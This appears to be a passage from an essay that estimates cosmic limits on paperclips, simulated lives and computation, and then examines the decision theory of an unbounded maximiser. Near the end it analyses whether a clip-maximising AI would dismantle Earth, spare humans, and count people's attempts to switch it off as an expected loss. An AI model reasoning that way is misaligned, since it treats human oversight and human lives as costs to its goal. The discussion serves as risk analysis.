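The conversion could be quick. Suppose the agent has built 30-gram replicators with a total mass equal to the Sun's, and each can turn another into clips in a year. If half the machines turn the other half into clips every year, only one will remain after 106 years, ignoring the time they spend travelling to each other.

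The last dismantling machine is still a problem, because nothing is left to take it apart. But even if the agent left a 500-tonne machine beside each of its nearly 10^35 heaps of clips, it would lose only one clip in 160 billion. It could lose less by using a series of ever lighter machines, each of which takes apart the one before. It could also build the last machine mainly from finished clips, with a catch that releases them at the end.

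A more serious objection is that some machines might not follow an instruction to dismantle themselves, and only those would remain. This resembles Arun's argument about rogue machines, but his machines took over by copying themselves, and the agent needs no new machines at this stage. If the agent has disabled copying, a machine that escapes dismantling wastes only its own mass.

A fault that arose while the machines were still multiplying would be harder to deal with. A machine with a broken dismantling routine could make clips as well as any other, so the fault might spread unnoticed until the end. The agent could guard against this by dismantling a few machines from every generation as a test, and by having machines take apart their neighbours instead of themselves.

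An agent that wants only clips has no reason to preserve itself except to make or save clips. A 30-gram machine contains enough material for thirty one-gram clips, so the agent should keep it only if it can make or save more than thirty. An agent that counts object-years might therefore keep many machines for repairs, but one that wants the most clips existing at one time has no use for machines once that number peaks.

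### Keeping a standing stock in repair

Upkeep lowers the standing stock because the agent has to preserve its early clips until the last ones are ready, and repairs use up material.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let λ be the share of clips that need repair each year, ε the share of a clip's material that each repair loses, and T the number of years of upkeep. The agent keeps N clips of mass m, which together weigh N × m. Over T years it makes N × λ × T repairs, and each loses a mass of ε × m. The clips and the losses must both come out of the available matter:

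N × m + N × λ × T × ε × m = M

Solving for N gives

N = M / [m(1 + λεT)].

Suppose one clip in a million needs repair each year, each repair loses 1% of the clip, and upkeep lasts ten billion years. Then λεT is 10^−6 × 10^−2 × 10^10 = 100, and the cap falls from 6.7 × 10^54 clips to 6.6 × 10^52. If upkeep lasted a hundred million years, λεT would be 1 and the cap would fall by half.

This toy model uses invented rates. It assumes that λ and ε never change, that spare material never degrades, and that the agent never recovers what it loses. Cold clips in a sheltered heap might need far fewer repairs. Sandberg and colleagues considered storing data in matter for extremely long periods. They concluded that repairs would always be necessary, but could be very rare if each stored bit was heavy enough.

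The agent can also shorten T by storing the iron in large blocks and making all the clips shortly before the chosen date. Its expansion would take about 100 billion years, and clips made on arrival at the nearest galaxies would need upkeep for most of that time. Damage to a block hardly matters, because the agent will melt it anyway. The agent would have to fix the date before the expansion begins, since most of its settlements could never exchange messages later.

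### Remaking the same clips

For the cumulative count, the limit is how often the agent can remake its clips before it runs out of steel or energy.

If each remaking loses a share ε of the steel, the first round makes M/m clips, the second makes (1 − ε) times as many, and so on. The total is

M/m × [1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + …] = M / (m × ε).

With a loss of 1% per round, the agent can make a total of 6.7 × 10^56 clips, a hundred times as many as it could have at once. The first 69 rounds produce half of them. With a loss of one part in a million, the total is 6.7 × 10^60. The same limit applies to repairs in the upkeep model, because each repair also removes a mass of ε × m.

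If the losses are small enough, energy becomes the limit instead. Melting a gram of iron that starts at room temperature takes about 1,300 joules. Fusing a gram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.4 × 10^11 joules, enough to melt a one-gram clip 500 million times.

The agent doesn't have to sacrifice much matter for this energy, since it can turn the spent fuel into clips too. Fusing all the ordinary matter in reach into iron would release about 6.7 × 10^51 × 6.4 × 10^14 ≈ 4.3 × 10^66 joules. At 1,300 joules a clip, the cumulative count could reach

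4.3 × 10^66 / 1,300 ≈ 3 × 10^63 clips,

or about 500 million times the largest standing stock. The agent would have to leave most of its hydrogen unfused until it needed the energy. Getting rid of the heat would also take time. Over the 100 billion years that a furnace as bright as the Sun would need for one Sun's mass, 500 million remakings come to one every 200 years for each clip.

For energy to be the tighter limit, ε must be below about two parts in a billion. Any furnace on Earth loses far more iron than that to rust, slag and vapour, but recovering it takes fairly little energy. Turning iron oxide back into metal takes about 7,000 joules a gram, so if 1% of a clip oxidised every time, recovery would add only about 70 joules to the 1,300. The loss is permanent only if the iron escapes into space, which a closed furnace could largely prevent. An agent with enough time could therefore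 get much closer to the energy limit than to the limit for a 1% loss.

The energy limit isn't fixed by physics either, because 1,300 joules is the energy used by one particular method. If the agent recovered 90% of the heat from cooling clips and used it to warm the next batch, the total would rise tenfold. Straightening a clip and bending it again would take perhaps a thousandth as much energy as melting it. But steel wire cracks after a few sharp bends, so the agent would still have to heat it regularly. It is also doubtful whether a rebent wire is a new clip, so anyone specifying a cumulative count would have to say how thoroughly the agent must destroy a clip before the next one counts.

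A better source of energy would also help. An agent that could turn matter completely into energy could make about 5 × 10^65 clips, although it would have to consume its stock of steel by the end. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that dark matter could supply energy if its particles annihilate one another. Using all of it as well would raise the total to about 3 × 10^66.

### How long a clip can last

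For an agent that counts object-years, the limit depends on how long solid matter lasts.

Some astronomical changes would destroy only part of the stock. Sandberg and colleagues note that over about 10^19 years, close encounters between stars break up galaxies. Many stars escape into empty space, and the central black hole swallows the rest. Heaps of clips orbiting in a galaxy would also either escape or be swallowed, but those that escaped would suffer little harm.

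Proton decay would be harder to escape. Nobody has ever observed it, but many grand unified theories, which combine all the forces of nature except gravity, predict it. Adams and Laughlin (1997), in *A Dying Universe*, give a rough formula for the average lifetime of a proton in the simplest of these theories:

τ ≈ 10^37 years × (M_X / 10^16 GeV)⁴

Here M_X is the mass of a hypothetical particle that makes the decay possible, and 1 GeV is roughly the mass of a proton. If that particle were ten times heavier, protons would last ten thousand times longer. Other theories allow only slower kinds of decay, such as reactions that need two protons at once. Adams and Laughlin include these and put the lifetime between 10^32 and 10^200 years.

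The best tests of proton decay come from Super-Kamiokande, a tank in Japan that holds 50,000 tonnes of water and more than 11,000 light sensors. A decaying proton should produce a distinctive flash. *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2020) covers 22 years of data and reports no decays into a positron and a neutral pion, the route that many grand unified theories favour. If protons lasted 2.4 × 10^34 years before decaying this way, about six decays should have occurred in the water under observation, though the detector would have missed some of them. The physicists therefore set that figure as the lower limit on the proton's lifetime for this decay, at 90% confidence.

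Each limit applies to only one type of decay, and some are much weaker. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, looked for decays that produce two neutral pions. They found one candidate for each of the two decays, about as many as expected from atmospheric neutrinos, and set limits of 7.2 × 10^33 and 4.5 × 10^33 years. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) gives a limit of 1.72 × 10^33 years for decay into a positron and an unseen particle, and 0.61 × 10^33 years for decay into an unseen particle and an antimuon, a heavier relative of the positron. *Search for nucleon decay via p→νπ+ and n→νπ0* (2025) gives only 3.5 × 10^32 years for decay into a neutrino and a charged pion.

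If protons decayed by all seven routes in these papers at the fastest rates the searches allow, they would last only about 2 × 10^32 years on average. There is no particular reason to expect this, but the possibility means that 2.4 × 10^34 years is not a firm minimum for the lifetime of matter.

Suppose nevertheless that protons last that long, and that neutrons inside nuclei do too. A one-gram clip contains about 6 × 10^23 of these particles, so it would lose one roughly every 40 billion years. Losing a proton turns the most common kind of iron into manganese. Losing a neutron does the same after a further radioactive decay. Half the iron would have changed after about 3 × 10^32 years, but the clip would take 1.7 × 10^34 years to lose half its mass. After about six half-lives, or 10^35 years, almost everything left would be hydrogen, according to Adams and Laughlin's calculation for an iron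 planet.

A clip that must stay mostly iron thus lasts about one fifty-sixth as long as one that only has to keep half its mass. With 6.7 × 10^54 clips, the total is 2 × 10^87 object-years if they must stay mostly iron and 1.1 × 10^89 if they only have to keep half their mass. The 100 billion years the agent spends travelling are negligible compared with these lifetimes.

These totals assume that nothing else destroys the clips first. In the upkeep model, a stock that loses a share λε of its material each year yields at most M / (m × λ × ε) object-years. With the invented rates from the earlier example, that is only 6.7 × 10^62 object-years. Proton decay would set the limit only if the agent kept its other losses below about one part in 10^32 a year.

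The agent would have to use energy just as sparingly. If it kept a gram of hydrogen for every gram of clips, it could melt and remake each clip only once every 5 × 10^25 years or so. Sandberg and colleagues similarly conclude that civilisations that want to compute for as long as possible eventually run out of energy, because slow damage forces them to keep making repairs.

If protons never decay, clips could last much longer, but not forever. Sandberg and colleagues cite the physicist Freeman Dyson's calculation that matter behaves like a liquid over about 10^65 years. Even at absolute zero, quantum mechanics occasionally lets an atom slip past its neighbours, so a clip would slowly lose its shape. The time this takes is very sensitive to the energy barrier that keeps atoms in place. Halving the barrier Dyson assumed for iron would reduce the time to around 10^40 years. In either case, the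 agent could recast the clips if it still had fuel.

Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024) propose a different limit in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants*, where they calculate that gravity makes all massive objects evaporate, much as physicists expect black holes to do. Neutron stars would last about 10^68 years, and less dense objects would last longer, because lifetime is proportional to density to the power −3/2. Extending this rule to steel gives about 3 × 10^88 years. The method is controversial. *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"* (2023) argues that its main formula conflicts with established results on how electric fields create particles, but *Reply to "Comment on 'Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation'"* (2023) rejects this objection. If the formula is right, it would matter only to an agent that had already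 found a way to stop its clips from flowing out of shape.

Storing matter in dead stars wouldn't preserve it forever either. According to *The Gravitational Demise of Cold Degenerate Stars*, tiny black holes would form inside these stars and evaporate, which would destroy the stars even if protons didn't decay in the usual way.

Iron has the advantage that its nuclei are among the most stable, whereas lighter elements slowly fuse even when cold. Adams and Laughlin, drawing on Dyson, estimate that such reactions would take about 10^1500 years in a planet. If protons are stable, an agent that filled the universe with diamond and kept the crystals intact for that long would see them turn into iron.

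The table gives the totals for one-gram clips if the agent uses all 6.7 × 10^51 kilograms of ordinary matter within reach. With the middle estimate of f, about 0.2, each total would be roughly a fifth as large.

| Counting rule | Assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Standing stock | No upkeep | 6.7 × 10^54 clips |
| Standing stock | Upkeep with λεT = 100 | 6.6 × 10^52 clips |
| Cumulative count | Each remaking loses 1% of the steel | 6.7 × 10^56 clips |
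| Cumulative count | No steel lost; fusion supplies 1,300 joules a clip | 3 × 10^63 clips |
| Object-years | Protons last 2.4 × 10^34 years; clips must stay mostly iron; no other losses | 2 × 10^87 clip-years |
| Object-years | Protons never decay; clips keep their shape for 10^65 years; no repairs | 7 × 10^119 clip-years |

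## Counting minds and computations instead of things

However often an agent remakes its clips, each one ties up a gram of steel for as long as it lasts. A mind that runs as a computer program needs no matter of its own. The same hardware can run one life, clear its memory and run another, so a kilogram of machinery has no fixed number of lives in it. Energy and time run out instead. (All this assumes that a simulated mind counts as a mind.)

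For an agent that counts lives, N = M × f / m gives only the number of computers. The number of lives is

N = W / (n × q)

where W is the energy the agent can spend, n is the number of steps in each life that cost energy, and q is the energy that each of those steps costs.

### What it costs to erase a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer found the lowest possible value of q. A bit of computer memory is either 0 or 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. That lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall. The memory loses k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), so something else has to gain at least as much. If that is the surroundings, at temperature T, they must absorb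 heat of at least

q = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, it is about 110 times less.

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to all computing. Flipping a bit erases nothing, because flipping it again restores it, but combining two bits into one usually loses information, because several inputs give the same output. Sandberg and colleagues describe how a reversible computer avoids this loss. It keeps every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and retraces its steps until its memory is back in its starting state. In principle, only setting up the input and writing the output require energy. A life simulated in this way would run forwards and then backwards, and whoever sets the counting rule would have to decide whether that makes one life or two.

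Reversible computing can't reduce the energy needed to zero, because new memory has to start blank and errors need correcting. Heat can knock a bit over the energy barrier between 0 and 1, and even close to absolute zero the bit can tunnel through. Errors are rarer in cold, heavy bits, but correcting one means erasing something. The computer can move the faulty bit into spare memory, but it must eventually clear that memory too. So n is the number of erasures in a life, which could be much smaller than the number of operations. If only one operation in a million required an erasure, the same energy would support a million times as many lives.

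### From energy to lives

Suppose that simulating a human brain takes 10^18 operations a second, that a life lasts 100 years, and that every operation erases one bit at room temperature. A century is 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so a life takes 3.2 × 10^27 operations and costs

3.2 × 10^27 × 2.9 × 10^−21 ≈ 9 × 10^6 joules,

roughly the energy in a quarter of a litre of petrol. A living brain runs on about 20 watts and uses 7,000 times as much in a century.

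Fusing all the ordinary matter in reach into iron would release about 4.3 × 10^66 joules, which is enough for

4.3 × 10^66 / (9 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^59 lives.

The same matter would make only about 10^50 human bodies of 70 kilograms each. The simulated lives would not all run at once. The mass of the hardware would affect how many could run simultaneously, but it wouldn't limit the total unless the agent ran out of time.

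The figure of 10^18 operations a second is the least certain input, because nobody knows how much detail a simulated brain needs. An agent maximising the count would also look for the simplest program that still qualified as a mind, just as a clip-maker would look for the lightest clip. If a mind needing 10^15 operations a second qualified, the total would rise a thousandfold.

### Bostrom's 10^35 and 10^58

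Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known estimates of how many people could ever live, which are at least 10^35 biological people or at least 10^58 digital ones. Both estimates start from the roughly 10^20 stars that probes could reach at 99% of the speed of light. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a LessWrong post, reprints the passage that explains the estimates.

For the biological figure, Bostrom assumed that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so. Each planet supports a billion people for a billion years, and each person lives for a century:

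10^20 × 0.1 × 10^9 × (10^9 / 10^2) = 10^35 lives.

For the digital figure, he assumed that a Dyson sphere around each star captures most of its light and powers computers that run close to Landauer's limit, with no reversible computing. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, enough for about 10^47 bit erasures per second at room temperature. Multiplying by 10^20 stars and 10^18 seconds of starlight gives 10^85 operations, the total in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the book. At about 10^27 operations per life, that makes 10^58 lives.

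Bostrom's estimates of how many digital and biological people there could be differ by a factor of about 10^23, mostly because the digital estimate uses far more of each star's energy. The biological population averages 10^8 people per star. At 100 watts each, their bodies use about 10^10 watts, while the Dyson sphere collects nearly 4 × 10^16 times as much. A simulated mind's lower power use, about 3 milliwatts instead of 100 watts, accounts for a factor of only 35,000. The remaining factor of about 30 comes from running the computers for 30 billion years instead of one billion.

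The 10^35 figure therefore depends mainly on the assumption that people stay on planets. Bostrom noted that housing people in O'Neill cylinders, which are large rotating space habitats, would raise it by many orders of magnitude. The 10^58 figure depends on the power a simulated mind needs, and Bostrom considered it conservative because reversible computing, colder computers or energy from dark matter could all increase it. But he assumed that no alien civilisation would reach any of the stars first.

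A commenter on the post questioned whether human lives are the right unit. Future minds might be immortal or easy to copy, or they might form swarms with no clear individuals. An agent with a precise definition of a mind could still count them, but anyone else would have to guess that definition to estimate the total.

### Newberry's estimates

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, calls Bostrom's figures extremely conservative and estimates the population from the available energy instead. He starts with an Earth population of 11 billion and multiplies this by two billion, the ratio of the Sun's total output to the sunlight that reaches Earth. That gives about 2 × 10^19 people around one star. For digital people, he assumes 1% of the star's output is available and each person uses 20 watts.

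| Where people live | Biological lives | Biological lives, corrected | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^41 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^50 | 10^54 |

The third column corrects an arithmetical slip. With 2 × 10^19 people around each of 10^11 stars, the Milky Way would hold 2 × 10^30 people at a time, but Newberry gives 10^25. (He describes the report as a working draft that probably contains errors.)

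Even the corrected 10^50 needs more energy than fusion can supply. Newberry's galactic civilisations last 2.5 trillion years on average. Using power at the Sun's present rate of output for that long would take energy equal to 17% of the Sun's mass, but turning a star's gas into iron releases only about 0.7% of its mass as energy. Limiting energy use to what fusion provides lowers the total to roughly 10^49. Fusion can supply enough energy for the digital total because it requires only a hundredth of the power.

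Newberry was mainly interested in the expected number of lives, which weights each scenario by its probability. He puts it at around 10^30, but this is hard to reconcile with his table. Even a one in a thousand chance of 10^45 lives would make the expected number at least 10^42. An expected number of 10^30 implies a probability below one in 10^15 for intergalactic settlement, yet Newberry says it would be unduly sceptical to think such travel close to impossible.

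### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so a joule will erase more bits as the universe cools. In 1979 Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation could take advantage of this by hibernating for longer and longer periods. Suppose that each time it wakes, the temperature has halved and it uses half as much energy as the last time. It can then erase the same number of bits in every waking period. The total number of bits erased grows without limit, but the total energy used never exceeds twice what the first period took.

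This works only if the temperature keeps falling. Krauss and Starkman point out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that it won't if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Accelerating expansion creates an event horizon that gives off faint radiation, much as a black hole's horizon is thought to, and this radiation has a fixed temperature. A computer can get colder than that only by running a refrigerator, which uses energy. Each erasure therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of erasures.

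Hibernation also requires an alarm clock. Krauss and Starkman argue that every clock eventually fails, and that a clock in surroundings above absolute zero needs some minimum power to run. They also think reversible computing would not help, because a finite supply of information allows only a finite number of different computations, and a mind with limited memory has to erase old memories to make room for new ones.

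Sandberg and colleagues, however, put the minimum temperature at 2.67 × 10^−30 kelvin, which is 10^30 times colder than today. The background radiation should reach it in about 1.4 trillion years. They argued that a civilisation could do up to 10^30 times as much computing if it gathered its resources early and waited to use them. The Earth's mass, converted entirely to energy, could then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. They called this strategy aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and proposed it as a reason why we see no aliens.

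Most of that gain is very slow to collect, because a computer warms itself as it runs and cold objects radiate heat very slowly. Sandberg and colleagues imagined a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies that converts all its ordinary matter into energy. The table gives their three cases, with the gain calculated relative to running at 2.7 kelvin.

| Working temperature (kelvin) | Power (watts) | Running time (years) | Bits erased | Gain |
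|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10^−6 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 10^33 | 2 × 10^90 | 4 × 10^5 |
| 10^−8 | 10^10 | 6 × 10^44 | 10^93 | 3 × 10^8 |
| 10^−30 | 10^−75 | about 10^130 | 10^115 | 10^30 |

In the top row, the computer has to finish before protons decay. The paper gives 10^80 erasures for this case, but the paper's own figures for power, time and temperature imply about 2 × 10^90. A later deadline would help only a little, because the number of erasures grows with the fourth root of the running time. In the bottom row, the computer would have to pause for 10^17 years after each erasure to let the heat escape.

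Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, raise a more basic objection. They say Sandberg and colleagues assume that all the entropy from erasing bits has to go into the background radiation, when in today's universe it could go into many other things.

Imagine a hot block and a cold block with an engine running between them. The engine supplies the work to erase bits, and the cold block absorbs the entropy. This can go on until the blocks reach the same temperature. In total, they can erase

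(S_max − S) / (k ln 2) bits,

where S is the blocks' entropy at the start and S_max is the most they can have with the same energy. Physicists call the difference negentropy. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula, so waiting for it to fall gains nothing. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory, today or in a trillion years.

Waiting does pay once everything the agent controls has reached a single temperature, T_R. The only difference left to exploit is the one between the agent's matter and the sky, and Bennett and colleagues calculate that this is enough to erase

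C / (k ln 2) × [T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)] bits,

where C is the heat capacity of the matter and T is the temperature of the sky. If the sky is ten times colder than the matter, the bracket is 6.7, and if it is a hundred times colder, the bracket is 94. An agent that used each small drop in temperature as it happened would get almost nothing, because halving the size of the drop quarters the number of erasures. Even then, the agent could put off the wait by trapping some of the background radiation in insulated containers and using it as another cold block, as long as it still had matter to build them from.

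Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that a civilisation should take control of matter as early as it can and need not leave its computers idle. They say this applies to any goal that takes work to achieve, such as galaxy-scale art, so it would also apply to remaking paperclips.

Their objection seems right about the present, when stars are hot and most of space is cold. It doesn't rule out a large gain in the far future, after the agent has used up every temperature difference it controls. Bennett and colleagues say it is unclear whether that gain would remain in a more realistic model, since the background radiation will become too thin to carry heat away quickly and there are limits to how well anything can be insulated. The factor of 10^30 is best treated as a theoretical maximum for that last stage, and Bostrom's 10^58 lives shouldn't be multiplied by it.

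### The outer limits on storage and speed

If the agent wants as many minds as possible to exist at one time, and a stored mind counts even when it isn't running, matter becomes the limit again. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the Milky Way could store 9.3 × 10^66 bits at one bit per carbon atom. They suggest a diamond in which carbon-12 stands for 0 and carbon-13 for 1. The agent would have to be able to read and write every atom. By comparison, magnetic storage uses about a million atoms per bit, and DNA can use as few as 32.

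The reachable region would yield 3.4 × 10^77 carbon atoms, which would store the same number of bits at one bit per atom. If recording a mind took 10^17 bits, which is only a guess, each recorded mind would weigh two micrograms and the carbon would be enough for about 3 × 10^60 of them.

The laws of physics seem to allow far more than one bit per atom. The Bekenstein bound says that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

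2πRE / ħc

units of information, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. (Strictly, one of these units is about 1.4 bits, which makes no difference at this scale.) Sandberg and Manheim calculate 8.3 × 10^121 bits for the reachable universe. Like their formula for the reachable mass, this uses a radius of 14.5 billion light years and includes dark matter. Ordinary matter alone, within 16.5 billion light years, gives about 2 × 10^121.

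The bound limits how many distinguishable states a region can have, whether or not any technology could write information into them or read it back. Reaching 8.3 × 10^121 bits would mean storing more than 10^44 bits for every carbon atom the agent could make. The average energy available per bit would be about 4 × 10^−53 joules. A photon with that little energy would have a wavelength about 40 times the radius of the region, so it wouldn't fit inside.

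A black hole reaches the bound for its size, but nobody knows how to use one as a memory. If a memory were spread across the reachable universe, most of its parts could never exchange signals. Sandberg and Manheim note that the storage accessible from any one place shrinks as distant parts pass beyond the cosmological horizon.

Quantum mechanics also limits how fast a computer can run, even if it never erases anything. The Margolus–Levitin bound limits a system to at most 6 × 10^33 operations a second for each joule of energy it contains. The ordinary matter within reach contains about 6 × 10^68 joules, counting its mass as energy. If it computed at the maximum rate until protons decayed, after 2.4 × 10^34 years, it would perform about 3 × 10^144 operations, enough for 10^117 simulated lives. No known design comes close to this rate, because almost all the energy in an ordinary computer is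 in the mass of its atoms and takes no part in the computation.

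## What the limit means for an agent that always wants more

Whichever total an agent pursues, the cap affects its choices only through its utility function. Under the simplest function, U(*n*) = *n*, every object adds the same amount of utility, so the agent always wants more. Being certain of a limit on how many objects can exist doesn't change this agent's attitude to risk. If it is uncertain, the small chance that the limit is wrong can dominate its decisions.

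### Utility that rises steadily to the cap

Suppose the agent is certain that it can make at most N = 6.7 × 10^54 clips. Dividing every utility by N gives a new function,

V(*n*) = *n* / N,

which runs from 0 for no clips to 1 for the cap. Rescaling changes no decisions, so V describes the same agent as U. V is bounded, since it can't exceed 1, but it has no diminishing returns. Each clip adds about 1.5 × 10^−55, whether it is the first or the last.

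The agent therefore keeps wanting more clips as it approaches the cap, and it becomes no more cautious. Given a choice between 3 × 10^54 clips for certain and a coin toss that gives the full 6.7 × 10^54 on heads and none on tails, it takes the toss, which yields 3.35 × 10^54 clips on average.

The cap limits how much the agent can win from a gamble, and so the odds it will accept. An agent with *n* clips will stake them all on reaching the cap, *N*, if its chance of success is better than *n*/*N*. For the 6 × 10^27 clips it could make from the Earth, *n*/*N* is about 10^−27, so it would risk them all for a 1 in 10^26 chance of converting everything within reach. Once it had half the cap, it would refuse the gamble if its chance of success was below one half.

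### A second's delay against the Earth

The Earth contains about one part in 10^27 of the ordinary matter within reach. Each year of delay before setting out loses 1.8 × 10^−10 of that matter, because the expansion of space carries it out of range. For an agent that travels at almost the speed of light, the loss is

1.8 × 10^−10 × 6.7 × 10^51 / (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 4 × 10^34 kilograms a second,

or more than six billion Earths. Delaying the launch to collect the Earth's matter would be worthwhile only if it took less than about a sixth of a nanosecond, in which light travels five centimetres.

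Waiting can still be worthwhile if it improves the whole project, for example by making the spacecraft faster. An extra second of checking the probes is worth it if it raises the chance of success by more than 6 × 10^−18. Raising f, the share of matter that ends up in clips, from 0.20 to 0.21 would make up for starting about 270 million years late.

In practice, speed and thoroughness need not conflict much, because the agent can launch its probes first and leave machines behind to dismantle the Earth afterwards. Dismantling the Earth is then worthwhile if it yields more clips than the agent could have made with the resources it uses. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes about 2.2 × 10^32 joules, roughly what the Sun emits in a week. If the agent had to get this energy by converting matter, it would use up 2.5 × 10^15 kilograms, less than a billionth of what it gained. The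 agent would therefore still have reason to dismantle the Earth, even though the planet is a tiny share of the total.

### What human atoms are worth

An estimate posted on LessWrong considers how much such an agent would gain from the atoms in human bodies. It assumes that the agent can rearrange matter however it likes and values only atoms, in proportion to their mass. It also assumes that the agent is still confined to the Solar System, because one that had reached other stars would have little use for a few billion human bodies. At 70 kilograms each, 7.5 billion people weigh 5.25 × 10^11 kilograms. The planets weigh 2.6 × 10^27 kilograms, so human atoms would increase the agent's total by a fraction of about 2 × 10^−16.

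To keep people alive, the agent would have to give up more than the atoms in their bodies. The author guesses that a space station for everyone would need a thousand times their mass, or 2 × 10^−13 of the planets' total mass. Uploading them to computers might need only a thousandth of their mass. If the agent took a billion seconds to turn all the planets into spacecraft, setting aside material for the station would delay it by 0.2 milliseconds. The author calculates that the agent could lose more than a thousand stars because of this delay.

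That figure is too high, because it assumes 10^24 stars. The inventory of ordinary matter suggests that about 4 × 10^20 are within reach, in which case the agent would lose about half a star to the delay. Including gas, the loss would be about 8 × 10^30 kilograms, or four times the mass of the Sun. That is more than 10^16 times the mass of the station, so nearly all the loss from sparing people would come from the delay. But there would be a delay only if the agent needed every planet before it could launch, and in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan it needs only half of Mercury.

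One commenter replied that the atoms were obviously irrelevant and that the slowdown needed estimating. The author guessed that leaving the Earth untouched and building from other planets would delay the agent by a year, give or take a factor of ten. A year's delay would reduce the total by about 10^45 clips, while the Earth's matter would make only 6 × 10^27. If the guess is right, the Earth is far more useful to the agent as a place to start than as raw material.

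Another commenter pointed out that people might try to switch the agent off. Even a one in 10^20 chance that they would prevent its expansion would mean an expected loss of 6.7 × 10^34 clips, about ten million times what the Earth could supply. The author thought an equally slight consideration might lead the agent to spare people, for example as something to bargain with if it met another AI. Small effects on its chance of success would therefore matter far more to the agent than the atoms in human bodies.

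### If the cap might be wrong

An agent that had learned physics from evidence would presumably not be completely certain of the cap. Suppose it thinks there is a probability of 10^−20 that unknown physics would let it make 10^100 clips. A plan that succeeds only in that case has an expected count of

10^−20 × 10^100 = 10^80 clips,

which is more than 10^25 times the 6.7 × 10^54 it could otherwise make for certain. The agent would give up the certain clips for the chance.

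The agent might not have to give up everything. If it were just as likely to make 10^100 clips after following the ordinary plan, that possibility would cancel out when it compared the plans. It therefore needs to know how much each plan changes the probability of making that many. Using a thousandth of its matter for experiments would mean making 6.7 × 10^51 fewer clips, which would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of reaching 10^100 by more than 7 × 10^−49. An agent with this utility function would have to try to estimate probabilities that precisely, though it is hard to see how anyone could do so.

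The cap could also be wrong because, as Ord acknowledges, the expansion of space might not keep accelerating. An agent that gave this a reasonable probability might plan mainly for a universe without a horizon, where lasting a long time could matter more than leaving early.

A commenter on Manheim's LessWrong post *the upper limit of value*, which announced his paper with Sandberg, mentioned the physicist Lee Smolin's idea that our universe can give rise to new ones. Manheim replied that we would have no influence over what those universes contained, but that someone who judged them good might want to fill our universe with black holes to create as many new universes as possible.

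A clip-maker could also conclude that it should turn its matter into black holes instead of paperclips. A black hole of five solar masses uses up enough matter for 10^34 clips. If the agent thought each black hole had a 10^−20 chance of starting a universe with 10^55 clips in it, each would be worth 10^35 expected clips, ten times as many as the agent could make from the same matter.

### Pascal's mugging

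Yudkowsky named a problem of this kind Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back twice the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses because the mugger probably won't return. The mugger points out that if there is a one in a thousand chance he is honest, a two-thousandfold return would make the deal worthwhile. Pascal replies that such a large return is even less likely. But for any probability above zero, some return is large enough to justify the deal, and Pascal eventually hands over his wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

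Whether this works depends on how quickly the promises become less believable as they grow. Suppose the mugger adds a zero to the number of clips he offers. If that makes the promise twenty times less likely to be true, its expected value halves. If it makes the promise only five times less likely, the expected value doubles, and the mugger can keep adding zeros until the agent accepts.

He can also use a more compact notation. Going from 10^10 to 10^(10^10) takes only a few more characters. Even if the extra characters made the promise a billion times less believable, the expected value would still rise enormously, because the prize would go from a 1 followed by ten zeros to a 1 followed by ten billion zeros.

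Hanson suggested giving a low probability to any claim that one person can affect a vast number of others, since very few people can have that much influence. Yudkowsky objected that we would then have to reject a theory with that implication even if the evidence for it were overwhelming. Hanson's suggestion also seems less suitable for paperclips, because it assumes that the agent could have been one of the many affected, and an agent could never have been a paperclip.

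### Why the expected count may not exist

The expected count can also be infinite. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and awards 2^k clips if this happens on toss k. The chance of that is 1/2^k, so each possible value of k adds one clip to the expected prize. Since k has no upper limit, the expected prize is infinite, and the agent would give up any finite number of clips to play.

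The problem disappears if the agent is certain there is a cap. If no prize can exceed 6.7 × 10^54 clips, the prize in the St Petersburg game stops growing after 182 tosses, and the game is worth only about 183 clips. Without that certainty, something like the St Petersburg game can arise in every decision, as de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*.

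In his model, the agent gives its environment a number and gets a number back. It has seen the results for a finite set of inputs, and must work out the expected utility of one it hasn't tried. The proof depends on three conditions:

- The agent considers every computable function that fits what it has seen. A computable function is one that some computer program can calculate.
- Each of these functions has a probability above zero, and a program can calculate a positive lower limit for that probability from the function's position in a list of all programs.
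- The size of the utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least as great as some computable function that has no upper limit. U(*n*) = *n* meets this condition.

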